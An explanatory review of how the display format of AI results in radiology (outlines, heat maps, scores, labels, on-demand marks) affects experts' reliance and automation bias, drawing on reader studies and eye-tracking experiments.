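# How the Display of AI Confidence Affects Experts' Reliance on It

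## What can an AI system show an expert, and how is reliance measured?

Radiologists, dermatologists, pilots, baggage screeners and forensic examiners work with software that gives them a result and leaves the decision to them. The display format is how the software shows that result. It can be a mark on an image, a number, a category such as "high risk", or a written answer. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually compute more than they show. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays scores each abnormality it can look for, and the manufacturer and the hospital choose how much of this the radiologist sees. Their choice may change how often experts follow the software when it is right and when it is wrong.

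Most of the research comes from radiology, where computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, has a history of about 30 years (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*). Older CAD looked for features that engineers had defined by hand, such as a lesion's shape or texture, while current systems learn their features from large sets of images.

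### From the model to the screen

Leiner, Bennink and colleagues (2021) described in *Bringing AI to the clinic* how their hospital in Utrecht runs AI on scans. The finished image goes to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where radiologists view scans. An automatic message then triggers an AI platform, which fetches the image, runs the algorithm and returns the output. The output can be an overlay on the image, a structured report, or a priority score that moves the patient up or down the radiologist's worklist.

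Suppose the model finds a possible nodule on a chest radiograph and scores it 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The radiologist could see this result in several forms.

| Display format | On the screen | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localised highlight | An outline around the area | Location; the fact that the score passed a threshold | How far the score passed it |
| Numeric score | "62%" | Strength of the signal | Location |
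| Two-way category | "Abnormal" | The side of the threshold | Location and strength |
| Graded category | "Moderate suspicion" | A rough band of strength | Location; differences within the band |
| Written answer | "Possible nodule in the right lung" | Type of finding and rough location | The exact outline and score, unless the text includes them |
| Combination | An outline with "62%" beside it | Location and strength | Findings that scored below the threshold |

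Commercial products often combine different kinds of information. According to *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, Lunit INSIGHT, a South Korean program for chest radiographs, displays a region and its score only when the score is above 15%. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* describes a hospital where the worklist also has a column showing the highest score on each image, so radiologists can see the score before opening the image.

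The threshold removes a lot of information. If the screen shows only a category, scores of 16% and 98% both appear as "abnormal", and scores of zero and 14% both leave the image unmarked. Printing the score beside each mark lets the radiologist tell 16% from 98%, but images below the threshold still show no score, so the radiologist cannot tell one that scored just under it from one that scored near zero.

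Manufacturers also set the threshold for their own reasons. Lunit's 15% gave a sensitivity of 95% in internal tests, according to *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, meaning that the software caught 95% of the abnormal cases. A threshold set to miss very few cases will also flag weak signals, so a radiologist who takes "abnormal" to mean "more likely than not" will often misread it. *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening* lists recommended thresholds of 15 out of 100 for Lunit's product and 0.5 out of 1 for a competitor, qXR. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, studied a Turkish system that treats scores above 50 out of 100 as positive and withholds the rest. Even the researchers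 had no access to the lower scores, so they could not check whether the scores matched the observed frequency of disease. A score of 40 would produce an outline in Lunit's product and a clean image in the Turkish one, although 40 may not mean the same on both scales.

A coloured overlay on an image may be a detection mark or a saliency map, and the two can look alike. A detection mark shows where the software found something. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for makers of CAD, covers devices that direct a clinician's attention to parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. It lists the marks' size, shape, type of boundary and number among the things that can affect a clinician's performance. A saliency map shows which regions most influenced the model's output, and those regions may not contain any disease. For example,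 a model might raise its score for a collapsed lung because it detects the drain that a doctor has already inserted, and the map would then highlight the drain. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites a test on chest radiographs in which some saliency methods scored only 0.024 to 0.16 for localisation, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Lunit's heat map looks like a saliency map but works as a detection mark, because its developers trained the network pixel by pixel to map each abnormality.

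A score of 62% applies to one image, but experimenters often give the system's average accuracy instead. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, told participants that the AI had an accuracy score above 0.85 (on the AUC scale, explained below). In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, participants learned that the software had 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Such figures can help a radiologist decide how far to follow the software in general, but they are the same for every patient, so they cannot help identify the cases where the advice is weak.

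### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a doctor may distrust a program and still have to use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much participants said they relied on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice. Self-report therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for counting decisions.

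Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse of automation in 1997, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts.

Automation bias is narrower because it concerns the reason for the error. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, who described a tendency to let automated cues replace one's own search for information. This tendency produces two kinds of error. A radiologist makes an omission error by missing a tumour that the software also failed to mark, and a commission error by calling a healthy patient back because of a false mark. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that the bias is strongest when a machine labels a case as normal, so omission errors matter especially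 for formats that leave low-scoring images blank.

An error of this kind does not by itself prove bias, because the radiologist might have missed the tumour without any software. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that works unaided. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* included one and reported that participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software.

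Calibrated reliance means following the AI more when it is more likely to be right. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* places it in the middle of a spectrum from algorithm aversion to automation bias. The spectrum is useful but incomplete, because a radiologist who tossed a coin to decide whether to accept each result would also sit in the middle, with no calibration at all, and because one person can overrely on some cases and underrely on others in the same session.

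### A worked example

An expert reads 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. The AI is right on 80 cases and wrong on 20. When the expert and the AI agree, the expert keeps that answer.

| | AI wrong (20 cases) | AI right (80 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right at first | 15: keeps the right answer on 10, switches to the wrong one on 5 | 60: keeps all 60 |
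| Expert wrong at first | 5: stays wrong on all 5 | 20: switches to the right answer on 12, stays wrong on 8 |
| Right at the end | 10 | 72 |

The expert's accuracy rises from 75 to 82, which also beats the AI's own 80. When the expert is wrong at first and the AI is right, the expert switches to the correct answer in 12 of 20 cases. Researchers call this rate, 60%, relative AI reliance. But when the expert is right at first and the AI is wrong, the expert gives up the correct answer in 5 of 15 cases and keeps it in 10. The rate of keeping it, 67%, is relative self-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses both measures because either one alone is easy to maximise. An expert who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

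The choice of denominator greatly changes the result. Many studies count every final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance. On that count the expert overrelied on 10 of 20 cases, or 50%, because the total includes the 5 cases on which expert and AI made the same mistake independently. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 used the broad count and 10 used the relative measures. The relative measures suit research on displays better, since a display cannot have persuaded anyone of an answer they had already given. However, they require a recorded first answer, and they have rarely been used with trained people, since 20 of the 22 experiments recruited novices.

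With perfect discrimination between good and bad advice, this expert would have given 95 correct answers. The 13 missing answers consist of 8 refusals of good advice and 5 acceptances of bad advice. Pushing the expert to comply more often would not close the gap. The expert rejected the AI's advice 18 times and was right to do so 10 times, so always accepting it would lower the total from 82 to 80. That is still 5 more than the expert scored alone, although always accepting the advice involves no judgement about when the AI is right. A gain over the unaided score therefore does not prove that reliance is calibrated.

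### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Medical studies usually report sensitivity and specificity as well as the percentage of correct answers. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that a reader calls abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader calls normal. Among the 920 emergency patients that Damar and Yaman studied, CT scans confirmed a collapsed lung in 65. The software detected 59 of these, a sensitivity of 90.8%, and raised false alarms on 2 of the other 855 patients, a specificity of 99.8%.

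Both figures depend on the reader's threshold for calling a case abnormal. A radiologist who orders a follow-up at the slightest doubt will have high sensitivity and low specificity. To see the whole trade-off, researchers ask for a graded rating of each case, apply every possible threshold to those ratings, and plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity). This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case has a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on how the cases are ranked, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. A high AUC therefore does not mean that a score of "62%" is a true probability.

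A display can change some of these measures and not others. If marks lead radiologists to call more images abnormal without helping them tell sick patients from healthy ones, sensitivity rises and specificity falls, but the AUC stays the same. The AUC can rise without any change in patients' care if a display makes radiologists more confident in decisions they would have made anyway.

Specialists disagree about which measure should be primary. The FDA recommends an ROC-based measure for the primary analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, argued that sensitivity and specificity should be primary in detection tasks and the AUC secondary. They drew on a study in which ten radiologists searched colon scans of 107 patients for polyps with and without CAD. With CAD,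 one radiologist's sensitivity rose by 21 points and specificity fell by 15, and the AUC went down. Another gained no sensitivity and 4 points of specificity, but had one of the largest increases in AUC. These conflicts arose partly because the radiologists gave confidence scores only to places where they saw a polyp, so zero was the most common score. Changing one reader's scores for two false alarms moved the AUC from 0.84 to 0.96. Mallett and colleagues picked these readers to illustrate the problem, so it is unclear how common such conflicts are. Still, a display experiment that reports only the AUC does not show whether the display changed anyone's decisions.

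### How a reader study works

In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions, such as with and without AI. In the most efficient design, every reader interprets every case in every condition. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review, found a median of only six readers per study.

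The researcher must first decide when to show the AI result. In a sequential design, the radiologist gives an answer, then sees the output and may revise. This gives the counts in the worked example directly, but committing to an answer first may make radiologists more inclined to defend it. In a concurrent design, the radiologist sees the output from the start, as in many hospitals, and a separate session without AI provides the comparison. Because the radiologist gives no first answer, a difference between sessions on any one case could come from the AI, from the radiologist's ordinary inconsistency, or from both. The FDA recommends the design that matches the device's intended use.

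A radiologist who reads the same images in separate sessions may recognise an image and recall the earlier answer, so researchers leave a gap between sessions, known as a washout period. The FDA advises at least four weeks. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) examined 68 experiments open to this problem and found a median gap of 14 days. Researchers can also have half the readers start with one condition and half with the other, so that any advantage of going second cancels out. Only 22 of the 68 experiments clearly did so.

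When the same experts read cases with and without AI, the order of the readings affects whether the comparison is biased for or against the AI. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 cases with AI boxes and reread them without boxes at least two weeks later. Any memory of where the boxes had been would improve the unaided readings and make the AI look less helpful. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* used the opposite order, with an unaided reading followed by an aided one in the same sitting. Readers could find more simply because they were looking a second time, which would make the AI look more helpful.

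Serious disease is rare in screening, so researchers enrich the study set with abnormal cases to avoid needing thousands of images. Some also choose unusually difficult cases, which the FDA calls a stress test. Enrichment changes how readers behave and makes an AI's positive results correct more often than they would be in a clinic.

AI errors are scarce too, and researchers can observe overreliance only when the AI is wrong. Some therefore plant errors. Bernstein and colleagues invented the AI results for 90 chest radiographs, half of them showing lung cancer, and made 12 results wrong (8 false alarms and 4 missed cancers). This let them show the same mistakes under different displays. But with five radiologists, the four missed cancers gave only 20 decisions per condition. The researchers excluded data from a sixth radiologist, who saw through the cover story. The order of sessions was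 only partly balanced. The session without AI always came first, and the one with a box around the suspicious area always came last, after the radiologists had already read the same 90 images three times.

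## Does marking a place on the image help experts find abnormalities?

A radiologist can miss a visible tumour by not looking at it or by judging it harmless. A detection mark helps most in the first case, because it draws the eye to the right place. It helps less when the radiologist has already dismissed a shadow, since a bare outline shows only that the software flagged the spot. This limits what marks can achieve in mammography. According to studies cited in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), radiologists misjudge breast cancers more often than they overlook them, and they still miss many cancers that the software has marked.

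Marks may also make other lesions harder to find. A radiologist who spends time on a marked area has less time for the rest of the image, and one who expects the software to mark everything important has less reason to search it. Radiologists could then be more likely to miss a tumour that the software missed than if they had used no software. Marks help overall only if the gain in finding marked lesions outweighs the loss in finding unmarked ones.

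### How marks change where people look

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, used an eye tracker to record where 47 naive observers looked as they searched for a target on a screen. The CAD was a simulation designed to perform like a good commercial system. People with CAD spent much more time on the marked areas and searched less of the rest. Drew said in AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* that the gain on marked targets roughly balanced the loss on unmarked ones, so the marks gave no net benefit. The experiment is good evidence that marks draw attention away from other places, but it doesn't measure how large the loss would be for radiologists, who, unlike these volunteers, spend years learning to search an image systematically.

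Two later studies tracked radiologists' eyes. For *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 breast-screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women with and without AI. Half of the women had cancer. Each AI mark came with a suspicion score from 1 to 100. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* describes the marks as diamonds for calcifications and circles for soft-tissue lesions, colored red for the highest scores and yellow for intermediate ones. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* tested three radiologists on chest radiographs marked with plain boxes. Its eye-tracking results cover only the images on which a box correctly marked a nodule or mass.

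| Effect of showing marks | Mammograms, 12 radiologists | Chest radiographs, 3 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast or lungs looked at | Fell from 11.1% to 9.5% | Rose by 10.5 percentage points |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | Rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds | Rose by 1.3 seconds |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | No clear change (3.4 and 3.8 seconds) | Fell by 1.3 seconds |
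| Total reading time | No clear change (29.4 and 30.8 seconds) | Rose by 4.9 seconds |

In both studies the radiologists looked longer at the lesion when it was marked, but their search of the rest of the image widened in the chest study and narrowed in the mammography study. The difference may be real, since chest radiographs and mammograms require different kinds of search. It may also come from the order of the readings in the chest study. The radiologists read the images without boxes in the later session, and may have searched less then because they had already seen them. That would make the boxes appear to widen and lengthen the search. The mammography study is larger, and Drew and colleagues also saw a narrower search in untrained people.

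Although the mammography readers searched more narrowly with AI, their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity went from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.46). The radiologists found the cancers about as quickly without AI as with it, but spent an extra second looking at them when a mark was there. This suggests that the marks and scores mainly helped them judge what they were looking at. In the chest study, the boxes did draw the three radiologists' eyes to lesions sooner, and they got 83% to 99% of the marked lesions right with boxes, compared with 64% to 82% without. The benefit of marking a lesion probably depends on how hard it is to spot. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) similarly reported that CAD drew readers' eyes to polyps sooner in CT scans of the colon, although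 they took longer over each scan.

These averages include few or no cases in which the AI failed. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) deliberately included many in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the breast screening programme of the UK's National Health Service read 60 cases twice, first unaided and six weeks later with Lunit's software, while a camera tracked their eyes. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software, and they made fewer eye fixations, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47.

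That is only about one fewer fixation over a 30-second reading, a very small change in search for such a large change in detection. Reduced search could explain part of the loss, but some readers may well have looked at the cancer and let it pass because it had no mark. The AI session always came second, so familiarity with the cases might also have made the search quicker. But *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as reporting that fixations changed only where the AI was wrong. If familiarity were the cause, they should have changed everywhere.

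Readers also took longer on cases with more marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Some of the extra time may be because a breast with many suspicious areas takes longer to read even without marks.

### Outline, heat map or both

If marks work partly by attracting attention, their appearance should matter. Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, tested this by showing the same AI results in three ways. They took 249 chest radiographs from patients who had come to a South Korean emergency department in 2017 with acute respiratory symptoms. Five trainee radiologists, in their first to third year of residency, read all of them three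 times with Lunit INSIGHT, at least a month apart. Each time a radiograph came up, it had a different display:

- a plain outline around the abnormality, with the confidence score printed beside it
- a heat map over the abnormality, with red for high scores and blue for low ones
- both together

The researchers randomised the order of the displays for each trainee and each radiograph. They kept the manufacturer's 15% threshold. The trainees had to say whether the radiograph showed anything that needed further tests or treatment, and to describe up to three findings. An experienced thoracic radiologist, who also had the patients' CT scans, had judged 162 of the 249 radiographs abnormal by this standard. A trainee got credit for an abnormal radiograph only by naming at least one of the right findings.

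| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Individual lesions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline and number | 68.2% | about 89% | 75.2% | 63.9% |
| Heat map | 70.3% | about 89% | 76.5% | 66.8% |
| Both | 71.5% | about 89% | 77.0% | 67.5% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 70.1% | 77.8% | 81.4% |

Trainees had higher sensitivity (p = 0.007) and accuracy (p = 0.037) with the combined display than with the outline, and their specificity was no lower. The 3.3-point gain in sensitivity means that each trainee found, on average, about five more of the 162 abnormal radiographs. The heat map alone fell in between. It was better than the outline for individual lesions (p = 0.043), but its sensitivity for whole radiographs did not clearly differ from that of either other display. Because the trainees never read the radiographs without AI, the experiment cannot show how much any of the displays improved on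 unaided reading.

The experiment can't show whether a coloured area works better than a line, because the heat map was more conspicuous than the outline and also presented the AI's confidence differently. Its colour ran from blue to red with the score, so trainees saw the AI's confidence in every condition, as a number, a colour, or both. Hong and colleagues think the colour may have attracted more attention. Trainees may also have taken in a red patch more easily than "91%". Separating the two explanations would require a heat map in a single colour, or an outline that changes colour with the score.

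Hong and colleagues point out that colour may also lead a radiologist to ignore a weak finding, because a blue area looks unimportant, whereas a plain outline looks the same around weak and strong findings. They note that the system's confidence does not properly reflect the probability that an abnormality is present, so a low score may not justify ignoring a finding.

Three of the five trainees liked the combined display best, one preferred the outline and one the heat map. But the trainees also rated the combined display the most tiring to look at. Trainees reading 249 images for an experiment may tolerate this better than a radiologist who has to read a full worklist every day.

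### Why did the trainees reject correct marks?

In Hong's data, the differences between the displays are small compared with the number of correct AI marks the trainees rejected. The AI alone correctly identified an abnormality on 137 of the 162 abnormal radiographs. The trainees averaged about 116 with the combined display and about 110 with the outline. Even if the AI had also found everything the trainees found, the average trainee must have rejected a correct result on at least 21 radiographs with the combined display and about 27 with the outline.

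Hong and colleagues did not ask the trainees why they rejected the marks, but their caution seems partly sensible. The AI also raised false alarms on 26 of the 87 radiographs without a significant abnormality, while the trainees called only about 10 of those abnormal. The trainees could not tell in advance which marks were correct, so their scepticism made them miss real findings but also helped them avoid false alarms. Their accuracy with the combined display was almost equal to the AI's.

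The trainees also had less information than the specialist who set the right answers. A CT scan can confirm that a faint shadow is pneumonia, but on the radiograph alone it may look normal even when outlined. The mark doesn't show what the software found or why it matters, so a trainee who can't see a lesion inside it has little reason to report one.

Experts don't always reject marks at this rate. In the chest study with boxes, the three radiologists accepted between 83% and 99% of the correct boxes. They knew the software's stated sensitivity was 80%, and each image with a lesion contained only a single nodule or mass, which is easier to confirm than the mixed findings of an emergency department. The radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 60% to 79% without boxes and was within one percentage point of the software's 80% with them. They missed fewer lesions with boxes, but they also became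 much more like the software, and how much harm that does depends on what they do when a box is wrong or missing.

### Should marks stay hidden until the reader asks?

In traditional CAD, the software shows all its marks after the radiologist has finished reading, as a check for anything overlooked. Many of those marks are false, and radiologists learn to dismiss them. Researchers in the Netherlands tried an alternative called interactive CAD, in which the radiologist searches the mammogram without marks and clicks on any place that looks suspicious. The software then shows the outline and score of any finding at that place and keeps its other findings hidden. Interactive CAD can't alert the radiologist to a tumour they never noticed, but it gives them a second opinion on places that already look doubtful and shows them far fewer false marks.

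The 2010 study tested this by having four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who could read mammograms review 120 cases with and without interactive CAD. Forty of the cases had a cancer that radiologists had missed at the original screening. The outlines changed from yellow to red as the software's estimate of malignancy rose. With false alarms kept to fewer than 10% of the normal cases, the readers correctly located 25.1% of the cancers without CAD and 34.8% with it (p = 0.012). Both figures are low because the cancers were hard to detect and the limit on false alarms was strict. Average reading time hardly changed, at 84.7 seconds without CAD and 85.9 seconds with it.

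Readers who were not radiologists improved the most, from 25.2% to 39.2%. The four radiologists improved from 24.9% to 29.3%, although one of them did worse. The researchers also calculated the result of averaging each reader's suspicion score with the software's. For the radiologists this gave 32.7%, somewhat better than the 29.3% they achieved by looking at the software's score and deciding for themselves. With only four radiologists, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits with the results for Hong's trainees, who also left useful AI information unused.

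The average reader never uncovered about half of the software's 546 false findings across the 120 cases. The average reader also failed to click on about 5 of the 41 correct findings, so the software gave no help with those cancers. Because a mark appeared only after a click, the improvement must have come from better judgement of places the readers had already noticed.

That experiment compared interactive CAD with no CAD. Rianne Hupse and colleagues compared it with ordinary marks, as AuntMinnieEurope reported in 2012 in *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases, 80 of them with cancer, once in each mode. Sensitivity was 84% (67 of 80 cancers) with ordinary marks and 91% (73 of 80) with interactive ones. Besides being hidden at first, the interactive marks came with a suspicion score, while the ordinary marks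 were bare outlines. The radiologists may therefore have done better because fewer false marks distracted them, because they could see how suspicious each finding was, or both. Hupse's team thought the scores mattered because radiologists looked more closely when a score disagreed with their own impression. To test the effect of hiding alone, a study would need to show the same scores with both kinds of mark.

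### Rare cancers and the choice to ask

In Hupse's experiment 40% of the cases had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in real screening, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one.

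Kunar therefore tested the timing of marks on a set of images in which 10% showed cancer, still far more than in screening. Her participants came from a university participant pool, had an average age of 19 and had no experience of mammograms. She trained them briefly to recognise the cancers, and each saw 1,000 images in each of two conditions. Of the 100 cancers in each condition, 60 were correctly marked with a red box, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the normal images also had a box.

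In her first experiment, the boxes either appeared at once or stayed hidden until the participant had answered and asked to see them. Participants asked on only 34% of trials. They missed 32% of cancers when they had to ask and 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was 17% rather than 30%. Much of this difference arose because they saw fewer boxes. When they asked and the box was wrong, they raised more false alarms than when the boxes appeared automatically. Perhaps they asked mostly when they were unsure, and so were easier to sway.

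In the second experiment, participants always saw the boxes after giving a first answer, which they could then change. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared immediately, and raised no more false alarms. Kunar concluded that the delayed display should be the default in clinics, but her data support this only weakly. The advantage came from images where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was correct, participants missed more cancers with the delayed display (11% against 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer.

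The misplaced boxes may not have actually helped participants find cancers, because participants only had to press a key for "present" or "absent", without saying where the cancer was. Someone who had missed the cancer could see a misplaced box, change the answer to "present", and get credit for a detection. Second answers took only half a second on average, which left little time for a new search. Kunar thought that participants were trusting the box, and she recommended that future experiments ask for a location. In a clinic, calling a patient back over the wrong spot might still lead to the right diagnosis, but it wouldn't count as finding the tumour.

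Delaying the marks may not fully protect the initial search. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues, who found that people covered less of the image in their first look if they knew that CAD would follow. So hiding the marks at first keeps them from attracting the eye, but readers still expect the software to catch whatever they miss.

Radiologists who use AI every day seem to like having control over the marks. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand, each with four years' experience of AI for chest radiographs, and 10 people who develop or study such systems. Many of the radiologists wanted to consult the AI after forming their own impression, and they asked for heat maps that they could switch on and off over the original image. Several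 said they already read the film and reached a preliminary diagnosis before looking at the AI result, then went back to the film where the two differed. One found it annoying when the software produced a separate heat map for every tiny finding, and another wanted each highlighted area to show which abnormality it referred to.

These are preferences, and the interviewers did not measure whether a switch makes anyone more accurate. A switch also adds work. One of the AI experts warned that an extra click on a task done 100 times means 100 extra clicks, and that doctors won't accept it. If radiologists stopped clicking when they were busy, as Kunar's participants mostly did without any such pressure, hidden marks would not distract them but would rarely help them find a tumour they had overlooked. An overlay that appears by default and can be switched off avoids this problem, but radiologists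 then don't get a first look at the image without the AI's marks. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Gommers and colleagues have followed their eye-tracking study with further reader studies that compare AI information shown as soon as a case opens with information shown on request.

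## Does a highlight make experts more or less likely to follow a wrong AI?

A highlight could reduce overreliance because a claim about one place is much easier to check than a claim about a whole image. Suppose software wrongly labels a healthy patient's chest radiograph "abnormal". With only that label, the radiologist has to search both lungs for whatever the software found, and almost any faint shadow could be it. If the screen also shows a box, the radiologist can look inside it, recognise a rib crossing a blood vessel, and reject the result.

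The box could also make radiologists more likely to follow a wrong AI. A rib crossing a vessel can look like a nodule, and a radiologist who would otherwise have passed over it may see a nodule once there is a box around it. The highlight may also suggest that the software had a good reason for its answer. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a saliency map shows where the algorithm looked but not why, and can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing.

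In the same session, a highlight could make experts more likely to follow a wrong AI on some images and less likely on others, depending on how clearly each image shows the AI's mistake. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* predicted that radiologists who saw an AI's reasoning would judge better when to trust it and would also use its recommendations more often. These predictions are compatible when the AI is right but conflict when it is wrong, because a radiologist with better judgement should then use its recommendation less.

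A highlight also lets an expert check only what is visible in the highlighted area. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about several kinds of explanation from an AI that stages cancer, or works out how far it has spread. One kind let the radiologists check individual lesions, and their confidence in the AI fell when they found an error in one. But it didn't let them judge how the AI had got from the lesions to a stage.

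Research on explanations in general has not settled which effect is stronger. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. The review's definition of an explanation includes anything meant to explain or support the AI's advice, so its results are only a rough guide to the effect of highlights. A few experiments have tested more directly whether people follow highlighted advice when the AI is wrong.

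### "Normal" and "abnormal" labels, with and without a box

Bernstein and colleagues showed five radiologists the same AI results for chest radiographs in different ways, and made some of the results wrong on purpose. The radiologists had to say whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In every AI session, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the top right corner of the image, and an experimenter read the result aloud. In one session, each "Abnormal" result also came with a box around the suspicious area.

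The researchers also told the radiologists in two AI sessions that the AI's results would be kept in the record, and in the other that they would be deleted. The table shows how often the radiologists made the wrong decision on images the AI got wrong.

| | Missed cancers, where the AI said "normal" | False alarms, where the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label, result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
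| Label, result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label and box, result kept | 20.7% | 80.5% |

With the results kept, adding a box reduced missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04). False alarms fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). These percentages are estimates from a statistical model, and the improvement amounts to only two or three decisions out of 20 for the cancers and about two out of 40 for the false alarms.

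The reduction in missed cancers is hard to attribute to the box, because boxes appeared only on images that the AI labeled abnormal. The AI labeled the four cancers in question "normal", so the radiologists saw the same image without a box in every session.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort by letting them go straight to the marked area on "abnormal" images, which may have left more attention for the images labelled "normal". This is possible, but practice is a simpler explanation, since the session with boxes was always the radiologists' fourth reading of the same images. Practice should help with all kinds of images, and the radiologists did also detect more of the cancers that the AI had correctly called abnormal (p < 0.001). But a box around a real cancer should also make it easier to detect, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

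The false alarms are a more direct test of whether experts can use a highlight to reject a wrong result. The radiologists mostly did not reject them, and recommended a scan for about four in five of the healthy patients whose radiographs had a false box. The images may have made the false alarms hard to reject. Even without AI, the radiologists wanted a scan for about half of these patients, so many of the radiographs probably contained something that looked suspicious. A box helps an expert reject a false alarm only if the boxed area looks harmless. The radiologists also did not have to say where the problem was, so some may have recommended a scan because of something outside the box.

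A wrong "abnormal" label also swayed the radiologists more than a wrong "normal" label did. Without AI, they made the right decision on 48.6% of the false-alarm images. They lost about 70% of those right decisions when the AI wrongly labelled the images "abnormal", but only about 30% of their right decisions on cancers when it wrongly labelled them "normal". Perhaps they considered an unnecessary scan a smaller mistake than a missed tumour. The cancers may also have been easier to judge, since the researchers planted errors on cases where they expected radiologists to be right.

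Deleting the AI's result reduced false alarms from 86.0% to 80.5% (p = 0.03) and missed cancers from 33.0% to 26.7% (p = 0.13). Practice is less likely to have affected this comparison than the one with boxes, because three radiologists began with the "keep" session and two with the "delete" session. Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when the disagreement is on record, since agreeing is safer if someone sues. The radiologists knew they faced no lawsuit in the experiment, so the effect could be larger in a hospital. The comparison also shows that radiologists can rely more on a result without learning anything new about the patient. A highlight could increase reliance in the same way if it makes the result feel more official.

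### When the software leaves a cancer unmarked

When software uses marks, an image without any suggests "normal" even if the software doesn't print the word. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Alberdi and colleagues (2004) in which one group of readers read mammograms with CAD and another group read them without it. For cancers that the CAD had failed to mark, 21% of the readers with CAD said that cancer was present, compared with 46% without it. The groups contained different people, so differences in skill could explain some of this gap. But Taib and colleagues found a similar drop when the same ten readers read mammograms without AI and then with it.

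| Readings of cancers that the software missed | Detected without software | Detected with software |
|---|---|---|
| Alberdi: mammograms, CAD marks | 46% | 21% |
| Taib: mammograms, AI marks | 71% | 39% |
| Bernstein: chest radiographs, "normal" label, result kept | 97.3% | 67.0% |
| Bernstein: the same label, in the session with boxes | 97.3% | 79.3% |

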